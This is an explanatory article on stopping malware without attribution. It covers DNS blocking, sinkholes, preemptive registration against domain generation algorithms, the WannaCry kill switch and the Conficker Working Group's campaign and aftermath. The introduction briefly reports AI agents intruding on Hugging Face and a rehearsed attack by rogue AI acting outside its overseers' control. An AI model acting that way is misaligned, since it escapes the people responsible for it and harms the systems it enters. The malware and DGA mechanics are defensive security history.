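# Stopping malware without knowing its author: sinkholes and kill switches from Conficker to self-replicating AI

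## How malware can be stopped without knowing who wrote it

Malware is harmful software that runs on computers without their owners' consent. After infecting a computer, much of it depends on the internet to fetch orders, download newer versions of itself, or make a test connection before continuing. Defenders who control what it connects to can sometimes cut it off or shut it down without knowing who wrote it. Such a defence is culprit-agnostic, meaning it can go ahead before anyone has established who is responsible.

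The main examples are Conficker and WannaCry. Conficker began to spread through Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Within three months, security companies and the operators of internet domains were taking away the domain names its author could have used to command those machines, although nobody knew who the author was. When Microsoft announced the joint effort on 12 February 2009, it also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's writers, as Piscitello recounts in *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). WannaCry, which encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom, broke out on 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who publishes as MalwareTech, halted the version then in circulation the same day by registering one domain name. He had no idea who had written the program and at first did not know what the domain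 was for, according to his *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

The same question has since arisen with AI. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an intrusion by AI agents before anyone knew whose agents they were. Officials have also rehearsed an attack by rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it.

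### Worms, botnets and their controllers

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without human help. It usually gets in through a vulnerability, a programming mistake that lets an outsider run code on the machine. On 23 October 2008, four weeks before Conficker started spreading, Microsoft published a fix for the vulnerability the worm used (Aben, *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, 2009). Computers without the fix remained vulnerable.

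A botnet is a set of infected computers that take orders from whoever controls the malware. Here, "author" means whoever wrote or controls the malware, since outsiders can seldom tell the two apart. Orders and updates travel over a channel called command and control (C2). In the simplest design, every infected machine connects to one server. In a peer-to-peer network, infected machines pass orders and files to one another, so there is no central server to take down.

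Piscitello writes that a botnet stays dangerous for as long as its computers remain infected and can still reach the servers that direct them. Defenders can attack either condition. Remediation ends the infections by removing the malware and closing the hole it used, one machine at a time, with the help of owners who may not know they have a problem. Cutting the connection to the servers takes far fewer people, because malware commonly finds them by domain name, and a small number of organisations control where each name points.

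### How an infected machine finds its controller

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet service that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A registry runs a top-level domain such as .com and publishes the names in it, while a registrar sells those names to customers. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026) describes how a lookup works. The steps below use example.com as the controller's domain name, and somebody can change the answer at almost every step.

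1. The malware passes the name to the stub resolver, a small component on the machine itself. Anyone in control of the machine can falsify the answer here. The owner can do it with a local file of names and addresses. Malware can do it too: later versions of Conficker filtered lookups so that antivirus programs could not fetch their updates.
2. The stub resolver forwards the query to a recursive name server, or "resolver" for short, which an employer, an internet provider or a public service operates. If the resolver has a recent answer in its memory, it returns that. Its operator can also set it to reply that the name does not exist, though only the computers that use this resolver will get that reply.
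3. Without a stored answer, the resolver queries a root server at the top of the system, which refers it to the servers for .com. The root lists only whole top-level domains, so it offers no way to remove a single name.
4. The .com servers refer the resolver to the name servers for example.com. The registry controls this step. It can withdraw the name, which then stops working across the public internet, or point it at different name servers. The registrar can act as well, since it holds the contract with the customer.
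5. The name servers for example.com return the address. Whoever holds the registration chooses these servers and the address they give. A defender who registers a name before the malware's author does gains this power for the price of a domain, with no special authority.
6. The infected machine connects to the address and collects whatever is waiting there. The company that hosts the server can switch it off, police can seize it, and a network operator can block traffic to it.

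The *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats*, from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system (DNS), lists what a registry may do at the fourth step. For a name already in use, it favours a hold over deletion, because a registry can easily undo a mistaken hold, whereas a criminal can register a deleted name again. If a name is unregistered, the registry can reserve it so that nobody can buy it, or create it and hand it to defenders. Registries need to deal with unregistered names because malware authors have changed how they use the DNS.

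### Names computed from the date

Early malware carried the numerical address of its control server in its code, and police learned to seize that address. Malware authors then switched to domain names, which they could point at a new server whenever they lost the old one, but police learned to seize the names too. Gabriel Andrews, who co-chairs ICANN's working group on public safety, told this history in ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), the transcript of a public session, to explain why malware authors adopted domain generation algorithms (DGAs). A DGA computes a new list of domain names, usually each day, where infected machines look for instructions.

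A toy version of a domain-generation algorithm writes the date as one number, so that 5 March 2030 becomes 20300305. It multiplies that number separately by 3, 7 and 8. It then replaces each digit of each result with a letter, from a for 0 to j for 9, and adds a domain ending.

| Multiplier | 5 March 2030 | 6 March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | gajaajbf.example | gajaajbi.example |
| 7 | becbacbdf.example | becbacbec.example |
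| 8 | bgceaceea.example | bgceaceei.example |

The author runs this code a day ahead, picks one of the three names, registers it and points it at a server. On 5 March every infected machine computes the same three names and tries them until one answers, so the author and the machines don't need to communicate beforehand. Real algorithms scramble the date more thoroughly, so that one day's names do not resemble the next day's, but they work on the same principle and have the same weakness, which is that every infected machine carries the code. Anyone who extracts it can compute the names for 6 March, or for any day next year, and register or block them before the author can use them, a defence called preemptive registration.

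Defenders can use this technique against many kinds of malware. The survey *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) reports that Plohmann and colleagues reverse-engineered the algorithms of 43 malware families and computed more than 159 million names in advance. But in the toy example, the malware's author needs only one name, while the defenders need all three, every day, for as long as infected machines remain. Andrews pointed out that if the defenders miss even one, the criminals can reach the infected machines again and send new instructions.

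Malware authors can also make the domain names harder to predict. MITRE ATT&CK's *Domain Generation Algorithms Mitigation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that malware increasingly uses a seed, an extra starting value that can differ from one infection to the next, so analysts must recover the seed as well as the code. John Crain of ICANN said in the 2026 session that malware authors also add domain names already in use to the lists, including those of critical services, to make blocking risky. A defender who blocks every name on such a list without checking may cut off a hospital, for example.

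Acting against large numbers of domain names also involves paperwork. A registry for a generic domain such as .com is not allowed to register names for itself and owes ICANN a fee for each name registered, so it must first ask for an exemption, as the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network explains. Police who have a list of malware-generated names must contact every registry separately because no central hub distributes such lists, according to ICANN (2025).

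### Blocking, sinkholing and kill switches

Three different actions get described as "taking over the domain", and they do different things to the infected machine.

Blocking a domain name makes its lookup fail. A resolver's operator can do this for one organisation, and a registry can do it for everyone. The malware gets no orders through that name and tries the next one on its list. It stays installed and keeps running, and if it is a worm it can keep spreading, because it doesn't need a domain name to copy itself to a neighbouring computer. Blocking also leaves the vulnerability open and doesn't affect a peer-to-peer channel between infected machines. An organisation that blocks a name at its own resolver can log which of its computers sent the query. Rose and colleagues recommend doing so, because such a query suggests an infection. Reserving a name at the registry gives nobody a comparable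 list, because the infected machines never connect to anything.

Sinkholing lets the lookup succeed but directs infected machines to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the traffic intended for the malware's controller. This shuts out the author, as a block does, and also shows the defenders the address of every machine that connects. Hutchins's company had registered several thousand control domains in the year before WannaCry. It routinely registered unclaimed control domains and pointed them at its sinkhole, used the incoming connections to map infections and notify victims, and then studied the code for a flaw that would let it do more.

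The resulting list of victims is valuable but rough. Aben compared one day of Conficker sinkhole records, from 25 January 2009, with records from a network telescope, a large block of almost unused internet addresses where nearly all arriving traffic is stray or hostile. The sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses and the telescope 1.27 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both. The records differed because some machines connected through shared proxies, some traffic got lost on the way, and some of the scanning came from other sources. Aben concluded that many infected machines could be missing from both records.

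A sinkhole operator who receives calls from infected machines cannot necessarily control them. Aben described Conficker as designed to become a botnet under whoever registered its domains, but registering a domain only let someone receive the worm's calls. Conficker accepted only updates that carried a cryptographic signature made with its author's secret key, which a sinkhole operator did not have. Some other malware has lacked this protection, so a sinkhole operator could in principle send it instructions. Whether anyone should do that to a stranger's computer is more a legal question than a technical one. A sinkhole that only listens does not remove the malware, fix the open vulnerability or recover any stolen data.

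A kill switch is a condition in the malware's own code that makes it stop when met. Defenders can only find and satisfy a condition that is already there. WannaCry tried to connect to a fixed, unregistered domain and exited if the connection succeeded. Registering the domain and pointing it at a sinkhole therefore made the program exit on every machine that could reach the domain. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, calls this result close to unique, because researchers register such domains all the time and the malware normally keeps running. A kill switch also doesn't decrypt files or fix the vulnerability. A new version without the check would spread through the same unpatched machines, as MalwareTech warned within a day.

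Confusing these actions could do damage with WannaCry. A cautious administrator who saw computers contacting a strange domain might well have blocked it, which is sound practice against most malware. But WannaCry encrypted a computer's files if it couldn't connect to the domain, so blocking the domain would have let the encryption go ahead.

### Knowing the code and knowing the culprit

These measures depend on facts about the software, not on its author's name, nationality or motive. Analysts need to know which domains it will contact and on what dates, whether the list of domains changes, whether the software checks signatures, and what it does when a server answers. They find out by running a captured copy in isolation and by reverse engineering, which means working out how the software works from the finished program. A copy is usually easy to get, because a worm spreads to vulnerable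 machines that are left connected.

The amount of analysis needed before acting varies. Researchers needed Conficker's whole algorithm to register its domain names in advance. Hutchins registered WannaCry's domain after seeing a single query to it, and for a while that evening a colleague who had read the code thought the registration had triggered the encryption. A closer look at the code and a repeat of the test showed that the colleague was wrong, but Hutchins had taken a risk by acting before the analysis, and it happened to turn out well.

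Defenders need the cooperation of domain registries, which do not ask who wrote the malware either. ICANN's framework advises registries to weigh how urgent a threat is, where the report comes from, what evidence it contains and who is best placed to fix the problem, and the author's identity is not among these factors. Registries do consider who is making the request, and they may not trust that person. A registry that receives 10,000 domain names has to decide whether the analysis behind the list is sound and whether the sender is honest, and Crain said that the industry has no agreed way to establish either. Some registries will act only on a court order, and Piscitello notes that when a list changes daily, even one day spent processing the order can hamper the response.

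Attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an attack, serves other purposes. Police need a suspect to arrest, and governments need a person, company or state to sanction. Deterrence works only on attackers who expect to be identified. Attribution can also help prevent new versions of malware. Defences that work without it are weakest here, because they stop a program but leave the programmer free to write another. When defenders blocked Conficker's domains, its authors released a version that generated far more domain names. An arrest might have prevented that, but it would not by itself have cleaned any infected computers, and millions of machines needed protection right away.

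Stopping malware sometimes conflicts with identifying the criminal behind it. If a registry blocks a domain name in advance, the criminal never tries to buy it and so leaves no trace in anyone's records. Dennis Tan, who spoke for the registries in ICANN's 2026 session, described a way to collect this evidence and still block the name. The registry lets the criminal's registration go through, captures the internet addresses and other traces that come with it, and then immediately stops the name from resolving. The registry must act quickly because infected machines may already be trying the name.

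## Conficker: registering the worm's domains before its author could

In November 2008, the month Conficker appeared, the security company FireEye was registering the domains of another botnet, Srizbi, before its operators could, and was running out of money to do so. Srizbi consisted of several hundred thousand infected computers and sent about 40 percent of the world's spam, by the estimate in The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). A single hosting company in California, McColo, housed its control servers. On 11 November, the internet providers that connected McColo to the rest of the network cut it off, and Srizbi's machines stopped receiving orders.

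### The Srizbi precedent

Srizbi's author had prepared for this with a domain generation algorithm that produced a short new list of names every three days. FireEye reverse-engineered the algorithm and registered a couple of hundred names ahead of the criminals. FireEye stopped after about two weeks because it could not afford to continue. Keizer (2008) reports in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* that the criminals then registered the next cycle's five names and pointed them at new servers, mostly in Estonia. Late on 25 November, the infected machines connected, received a new version of the malware and started sending spam to Russian speakers.

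The Register reported that some 100,000 machines could reach the criminals' new servers for about 13 hours before the Estonian ones went offline. One server in Frankfurt was still running at that point. The criminals had written the Estonian servers into the new malware's code, which tied their machines to servers that were now offline.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that the effort against Srizbi failed and that the botnet's authors regained control. Measurements taken after the effort suggest that they regained little. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) identified Srizbi's messages by its network driver, which used settings that no ordinary operating system used. Srizbi sent between 30 and 45 percent of all spam received at a company in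 Tokyo from April to July 2008, but between 2 and 8 percent from January to March 2009. Sophos also found that the botnet had not recovered months later. The McColo shutdown, FireEye's registrations and the quick action in Estonia all contributed, but the figures don't show how much each did.

But the method worked only while FireEye kept paying for every name in every cycle, so the criminals could wait until it stopped. The company had identified more than 100,000 infected machines, and Fengmin Gong of FireEye told Keizer that registering the names "was just a way to buy us time" to clean them.

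### Variants A and B: 500 names a day

Conficker spread much faster than anyone could clean machines. For most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour, looking for machines to infect, contacted monitoring addresses run by SRI International, a non-profit research institute. By nine the next morning the rate was 115,000 an hour, according to a *New Scientist* article that The Rendon Group quotes.

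The worm's author released several versions over the next five months, and the sources label them differently. SRI called them A, B, B++, C and E, as did most of the people fighting the worm. Microsoft called B++ "C" and SRI's C "D", so "Conficker C" can refer to either of two quite different programs. The Rendon Group's history uses SRI's labels in its text but Microsoft's for some timeline entries.

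| SRI's label | Microsoft's label | First seen | Names generated each day | Main route for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 20–21 November 2008 | 250 over 5 top-level domains | Domain names |
| B | B | 29 December 2008 | 250 over 8 top-level domains | Domain names |
| B++ | C | 16 February 2009 | The same 250 as B | Domain names, or a direct push from another computer |
| C | D | 4–5 March 2009 | 50,000 over 110 top-level domains, from 1 April | Domain names and peer to peer |
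| E | E | 7–8 April 2009 | – | Peer to peer |

The dates vary too. Piscitello, for example, dates SRI's C to 20 February and E to 1 April.

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) analyzed the first versions at SRI in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. To compute the domain names, a machine infected with Conficker A first contacted a well-known website such as Google or Yahoo and read the date in the reply, so a wrong clock on the machine made no difference. It used the date as the starting value for a random-number generator. The generator produced names of 5 to 11 letters, each followed by .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. Each machine looked up all 250 names every three hours. If a name led to a working server, the machine requested a file from it.

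B repeated the process every two hours with different starting values and added .cn, .ws and .cc to the domain endings. Its list did not overlap with A's, so the defenders had 500 names to deal with each day. Unlike A, B also spread by guessing weak passwords on office networks, using a list of more than 240 common ones, and by copying itself to USB drives.

Several research groups worked out the algorithm without much trouble. Porras and colleagues computed the lists for several months ahead, registered some of the domains and counted the machines that connected. They estimated that Conficker A was active on about a million machines and Conficker B on fewer than three million, and thought press figures were probably too high.

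### From one buyer to the registries

By late January 2009, a security firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 of Conficker's domain names a day through a small registrar, Alice's Registry, and pointing them at sinkholes that security researchers ran. It was paying for the names itself, and on 28 January it asked ICANN for help recovering the money from the registries, as Piscitello recounts. Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom contributed some funds. Neustar, the company that ran .biz, considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable" because it placed the burden on a single person.

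Microsoft had also asked Neustar to register or block the .biz names. Rodney Joffe of Neustar asked ICANN to waive its registration fees, a request ICANN said it had never received before. ICANN agreed, and later waived the fees for all Conficker names. The formal exemption procedure that registries use today grew out of this case.

On 3 February, people already working against the worm briefed ICANN's senior management and the big registries at an ICANN meeting in Atlanta. Three companies, Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, managed all five domain endings used by version A. They volunteered to block the names themselves, and ICANN's security staff said they would approach the registries of country domains such as .cn. ICANN's lawyers agreed to work on contract waivers so that the blocking could continue until 1 April. The participants also decided that researchers would compute each day's list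 of names and send it to the registries, which would prevent the worm's author from registering them.

This solved the problem that FireEye had been unable to overcome, because the registries could reserve names instead of buying them. According to The Rendon Group, the people in Atlanta had Srizbi in mind when they made these arrangements.

China's cooperation had been a worry because .cn was essential to blocking Conficker B and the registry had close ties to the government. The Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a public holiday ended. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that the authorities even took over domains that were already registered, without first checking who was using them.

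The partnership went public on 12 February and became known as the Conficker Working Group. That day it held every domain name that Conficker A and B would generate for the next ten days. Microsoft's reward for information about the author got most of the press coverage, but the group itself hardly discussed the search for the author.

### The group's daily work

The group's analysts ran the worm's algorithm for a future date and sorted the resulting names by registry. A random string of letters is sometimes a real company's address, so they then had to check which names already had owners. The group called these names collisions and had to research each one. Some of the owners were ordinary businesses, and others were researchers outside the group who had bought a name to study the worm. A surprising number of the sites were spreading unrelated malware, and the registrar or registry shut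 those down, along with sites that nobody could verify as legitimate. A few genuine owners complained, and the group restored their sites quickly.

Leaving a generated domain alone could cause damage even when it clearly belonged to a legitimate owner. Variant B was due to contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March 2009, and the security company Sophos warned in a blog post on 2 March that millions of infected computers might overload the airline's website. The next day, Southwest pointed the domain at one of the group's sinkholes.

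Registries made the remaining names unavailable or registered them for the group, which directed the registered names to six sinkhole servers. The group decided to keep the sinkhole data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, because the security companies were competitors and regarded the university as neutral. The records were also sensitive, since a criminal could have used them to find vulnerable computers. Members also watched the sinkholes' daily figures for anomalies that might mean the author had changed the worm.

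Besides revealing the sender's address, a request to the sinkholes from Conficker A or B included a count of the other machines that the sender had infected. Porras and colleagues added up the counts from the top seven countries and got more than 27 million infections. They considered the figure vastly inflated, probably because a machine added to its count each time it infected the same victim again.

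On the day, members checked the list once more for missing names. Many had other full-time jobs and did this work in the evenings and at weekends. By late March at least 300 people were on the group's mailing list, and some members feared that the worm's author was among them. The group split into smaller teams for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data and other tasks.

### Why the group could not send a clean-up program

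The sinkholes could not answer infected machines with a program that removed Conficker, because the worm ran only files that carried its author's signature.

To send out an update, the author first computed a hash of the program, a number *M* that serves as a fingerprint because any change to the program produces a different number. The author encrypted the program with *M* as the password, then used a secret key *d* to compute a signature:

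Sig = *M*^*d* mod *N*

Here *N* is a very large number, and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Each infected machine carried *N* and a second number, *e*, chosen so that Sig^*e* mod *N* gives *M* back. The machine recovered *M* and used it to decrypt the program. It then hashed the decrypted program and, if the hash matched *M*, ran the program.

An example with small numbers shows why a defender would struggle to forge the author's signature. Let *N* be 33, *e* be 3 and the secret key *d* be 7. If the author's program has the hash 4, its signature is 16, because 4^7 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. An infected machine computes 16^3, which leaves a remainder of 4, and accepts the file. Suppose a defender's clean-up program has the hash 5. The defender can read *N* and *e* in the worm's code, but not *d*, and so has to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder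 of 5 when divided by 33. With numbers this small, trial and error soon gives 14. But *N* had 1,024 bits in variant A, or about 300 decimal digits, and about four times as many in B. In 2009, nobody was known to be able to find a signature for an *N* that large without the secret key.

For a time, a bug in B looked like a possible way around the signature. B computed its hashes with MD6, which a team under Ron Rivest at MIT had published only weeks earlier. The published code contained a buffer overflow, a mistake that can let an outsider run code. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) confirmed that B had inherited the mistake but found that nobody could use it to take control of infected machines. The worm's author corrected it in C with the same fix that Rivest's team had used.

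Some members of the group thought that a skilled enough team could still hijack the botnet, and described to The Rendon Group how someone might do it. One recalled a task involving reverse engineering and encryption that would have taken at least six months. Nobody started it, because they did not expect the joint effort to last that long.

The signature also protected the public. Without it, any criminal who registered one of the 500 names could have taken over millions of computers, and the group's mistakes would have been more dangerous. But the signature also meant that the defenders could only keep the author out.

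### The author's reply

Four days after the group's public announcement, SRI received a sample of B++. It generated the same domain names as B, and the researchers at first took it for a repackaged copy. Closer analysis showed that the author had changed 3 of B's 297 subroutines and added about 39. With the new code, another computer could give an infected machine the web address of a signed program, which the machine would download, check and run, so the author no longer needed a domain from the daily list. Porras and colleagues suggest that this may have been a response to the blocking, although a wish for faster updates would also explain it.

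C was a much larger revision, which left as little as 15 percent of B's code unchanged. It started to appear on machines infected with B at about 2 a.m. UTC on 5 March. *The Downadup Codex*, a Symantec report that uses the company's name for the worm, notes that C could not spread to new computers. Every machine running C had therefore run an earlier version and accepted an update from the author, so the blocking had failed to protect each of them.

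Porras and colleagues believed that most of these updates came through domain names that the group was supposed to have blocked. The Rendon Group attributes the failure to human error, such as mistakes in generating the lists, but it reports two missed names in one passage, on 10 and 17 March, and three in another. A third would make sense, because the wave that began on 5 March came before both dates. It started close to midnight UTC, when infected machines switched to a new day's list, and Porras and colleagues inferred that the author had a server waiting behind one of the new names.

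Estimates of how many machines changed over also differ. Porras and colleagues estimated from falling levels of scanning that about 20 percent of Conficker machines switched in the first wave, and as many as half of the remaining B machines in the second, on 17 March. The Rendon Group puts the total at nearly a million. The new botnet was large in either case. By 18 March, CAIDA, the research group whose network telescope Aben had used, was recording 14 million packets of C's peer-to-peer traffic an hour. The next day a member of the Working Group wrote to the others that they had "lost the battle from a/b to c".

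From 1 April, machines running Conficker C would generate 50,000 names a day instead of 250. The author had written that date into the code, which gave the group a little over three weeks' notice. The names used 116 endings under 110 top-level domains, because some countries have more than one ending, such as .bo and com.bo in Bolivia. The author had only to change a few numbers and lengthen a list, while the group had to persuade about a hundred more registries to help, in different countries and under different laws.

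Conficker C also had a peer-to-peer channel. Each infected machine used its own internet address to calculate which ports, or numbered entry points, to listen on. Another infected machine could pick an address at random, do the same calculation and test whether a fellow member answered there. Conficker C therefore did not need the starting list of members that many peer-to-peer botnets give each machine, which defenders can extract and use. Once a machine had a signed file, it announced this to others and passed the file on. Every recipient checked the signature before running the file, so defenders could not use this channel to distribute a clean-up program either.

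### What one missed name was worth

In the code that Porras and colleagues reconstructed, a machine running C picks names at random from the day's list of 50,000 and looks them up one at a time until it has made 500 attempts or downloaded a valid file. It does this once a day. In a test run, an infected computer contacted 500 names a day, matching the code, and a full round could take more than four hours.

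If the group missed one name and the author registered it, a given machine would have a 500 in 50,000 chance of trying it that day, which is 1 percent. (The code can pick the same name twice, so the exact figure is 0.995 percent.) The chance that the machine does not try it is 99 percent. If the group misses *k* names, the chance that a machine tries none of them is about 0.99 multiplied by itself *k* times. The share of machines that the author reaches in a day is therefore

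1 − 0.99^*k*

| Names missed in one day | Share of machines reached | Out of 1 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 95,600 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 634,000 |

The worm's author could not reach every machine through a hundred missed names, because some machines would try two or three of them and others none. The calculation assumes that each machine picks its names independently, which the reconstructed code implies but Porras and colleagues do not state directly. It also assumes that machines stay online long enough to finish trying their names and that the author's servers stay up all day.

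Machines infected with A or B tried all 250 names several times a day, so the author could use a single missed name to reach every machine that was online. That is why two or three mistakes in March did so much damage. With C, a single mistake mattered far less, but the defenders had many more chances to make one. If they had blocked 99.9 percent of the names, they would have missed 50 a day, enough for the author to reach 39 percent of the machines.

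The author could also register only a few names and wait. Registering one name a day would reach half the machines in 69 days, provided that each machine made a fresh selection of names each day. Symantec built a simulation to show that, under simple and rather idealised assumptions, even a few registered names could eventually produce worthwhile results.

These figures count only the machines that reached the author's server directly. If 10,000 machines picked up a signed file from one domain the defenders missed, each could pass it to others over the peer-to-peer network. Some members of the group came to suspect that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust the defenders while the author relied on the peer-to-peer network.

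### Country registries and the first of April

Throughout March, ICANN's staff contacted the registries of more than 100 country domains. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date or led to people with no authority to act. Each registry received a briefing and its own list of names. The worm's 50,000 daily names were spread over 116 domain endings, an average of about 430 a day for each.

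The vast majority of the registries cooperated. According to Piscitello, some would not block the names on their lists without a court order. The Rendon Group describes a narrower objection, that some registries wanted an order before blocking a name somebody had already registered. A few said that registering the names as requested would break their national rules, and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it.

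These registries had reason to be cautious. An informal group with no legal authority was asking them to withhold thousands of names, and a court order would have protected them if an owner sued. But even one registry that didn't take part could have undone much of the others' work. By the formula, if the author had registered all 430 or so of one day's names under a single ending, he would have reached almost 99 percent of the machines running C. Sixty-nine of those names would have reached half.

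The new algorithm started on 1 April, with journalists around the world watching, and nothing happened. The Rendon Group writes that all of the domains were blocked. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of registries that felt unable to take part, and Piscitello says that ICANN's staff and the working group had doubted that every registry would join in time. The working group had not expected an attack that day, because it would have been an odd time for the author to choose. The quiet day shows only that the author did not visibly exploit any gap in the blocking.

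### The April update and the question of control

About a week later, on 7 or 8 April (the Rendon Group gives both dates), the author sent an update through the peer-to-peer network. The update, variant E, went to machines already running C. It installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying for it. E was set to delete itself on 3 May and leave C in place. Other criminals were behind Waledac, so Conficker's author seems to have rented them access to the machines, though nobody outside knows what the arrangement was.

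The Working Group regarded keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet as its greatest success, and nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed for its history agreed. The 15 interviewees were members of the Working Group and also reviewed a draft of the history, so this is largely the participants' judgement of their own work.

The author still controlled the machines running Conficker C. In March the author replaced the software on about a million computers, and in April installed other criminals' programs on machines in that group. Blocking the domains did not stop the April update, because the update did not use them.

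The claim is better supported for the millions of machines still running A or B. The Rendon Group found no sign that the author had tried to update them or send them instructions after April. Most had no peer-to-peer channel, so the daily list of domains was still the author's main way to reach them, and the registries kept those domains blocked. This is why many members thought blocking the 500 names for A and B mattered more than blocking C's 50,000.

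It is less clear that the blocking stopped the author. Several members thought a determined author would have found and used a mistake in the registrations, as had already happened in March. The publicity may have made the author nervous, or the income from renting out the C machines may have been enough. The author's identity remained unknown, so nobody could confirm the reason. The registrations did force the author to wait for the defenders to make a mistake or to build another channel, and the author did both within five weeks of the meeting in Atlanta.

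## Conficker after containment: infected machines, unknown authors and lasting upkeep

Blocking Conficker's domains kept its author from reaching most machines running variants A and B, but the worm on those machines could still infect others. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the working group's sinkhole records to follow the worm for almost six years. In a typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began.

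Members of the working group told The Rendon Group that their biggest failure was leaving so many machines infected. They recommended putting more effort into clean-up from the start and coordinating better with internet providers, though some doubted that anyone could have cleaned every machine.

### How many machines stayed infected

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malware, estimated that Conficker A, B and C were on about seven million systems in October 2009, according to Piscitello. eWeek gives the same figure for 28 October but describes it as a count of internet addresses, which is what a sinkhole records.

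Later figures also mix addresses and machines. SecurityWeek halved an address count to estimate the number of PCs, while DomainTools reported only addresses. The latest public worldwide figure seems to be from *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019).

| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | More than 7 million addresses | eWeek |
| 2011 | At least 4 million addresses a day, or about 2 million PCs | SecurityWeek |
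| Late 2014 | Nearly 1 million machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| October 2015 | More than 700,000 addresses | DomainTools |
| July 2019 | Up to 500,000 machines | Bekker |

The last figure is higher than expected from the earlier trend. Asghari and colleagues found that infections in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. If a million machines in late 2014 had declined at that rate, only about 110,000 would have remained by July 2019. Clean-up may have slowed because nobody looked after the remaining machines, or the two estimates may have counted different things.

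Some local counts were small by then. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, recorded 565 Conficker addresses in the first quarter of 2019, but Conficker was still the third-largest botnet on the territory's networks.

### Why an address is not a machine

Many internet providers periodically change their customers' IP addresses. In Germany, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. If each country had 1,000 infected machines, a week of sinkhole records might therefore show about 7,000 addresses in Germany and 1,000 in the Netherlands.

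Over six weeks at the end of 2014, the Conficker sinkhole recorded 12 million IP addresses, although Asghari and colleagues estimated that fewer than a million machines were infected. Counting addresses can also miss infections, because 50 infected computers sharing one office connection appear as a single address.

Asghari and colleagues counted the different addresses that contacted the sinkhole in each hour and took the average, because few machines change address within an hour. This method misses a large share of infected machines, since many are switched off or silent during any given hour, but it can still measure how quickly the number falls. For example, if the hourly count includes a quarter of a country's infected machines, it drops from 250 to 125 when the true number drops from 1,000 to 500, so both halve.

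The sinkholes also went offline at times, usually for a few hours but once for several weeks, and each outage looked like a sudden drop in infections. So the researchers compared each weekly figure with the median for the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% furthest from it. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where something on its networks had probably blocked the traffic for months at a time. That left 62 countries. To compare large countries with small ones, they divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

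### How quickly the infections disappeared

In each country, infections rose, levelled off as the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. Asghari and colleagues described the decline with the formula

*H* × e^(−*γt*)

Here *H* is the count at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then, and *γ* is the rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009, which leaves about 63 percent of the infections after 52 weeks (e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.63). At that rate a country needs about a year and a half to halve its infections and almost five years to remove 90 percent of them. In the slowest countries, where *γ* was about 0.005, removing 90 percent would take nearly nine years.

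Peak infection levels differed far more between countries than rates of decline did, ranging from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers to over 1 percent. This was partly because some countries had more computers running Windows XP and Vista, which the worm could infect. After allowing for this, the researchers found that two national characteristics explained 78 percent of the remaining variation. The peak was 5.5 times higher in countries with a lot of unlicensed software than in those with little, and 2.2 times higher where information technology was poorly developed than where it was well developed. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that Microsoft would disable their software, so they missed both the fix for the vulnerability and Microsoft's removal tool.

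In many countries, Conficker also disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did. Much of its decline could therefore have come from people replacing old computers, and the owners of infected machines seem to have replaced theirs later than most.

### Did national clean-up programmes help?

By late 2011 Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programmes for cleaning infected computers. A typical programme collected the IP addresses of infected computers from sinkholes and other sources and passed them to internet providers, which could match each address to a customer and warn that customer. Germany's centre, which opened in 2010, also offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline.

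Asghari and colleagues expected infections in these countries to grow more slowly, peak lower and fall faster than elsewhere, but found no clear evidence of any of this. They ranked the countries by rate of decline and checked whether those with programmes tended to rank higher. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that if the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 54 percent of the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

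In 2010, between 64 and 89 percent of the infections in the countries the researchers checked were on the networks of consumer internet providers, not on the company or university networks that the programmes hardly covered. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes also confirmed sending Conficker data to providers. The providers may have done little with it, since contacting customers costs money and Conficker's author could no longer reach most of the machines.

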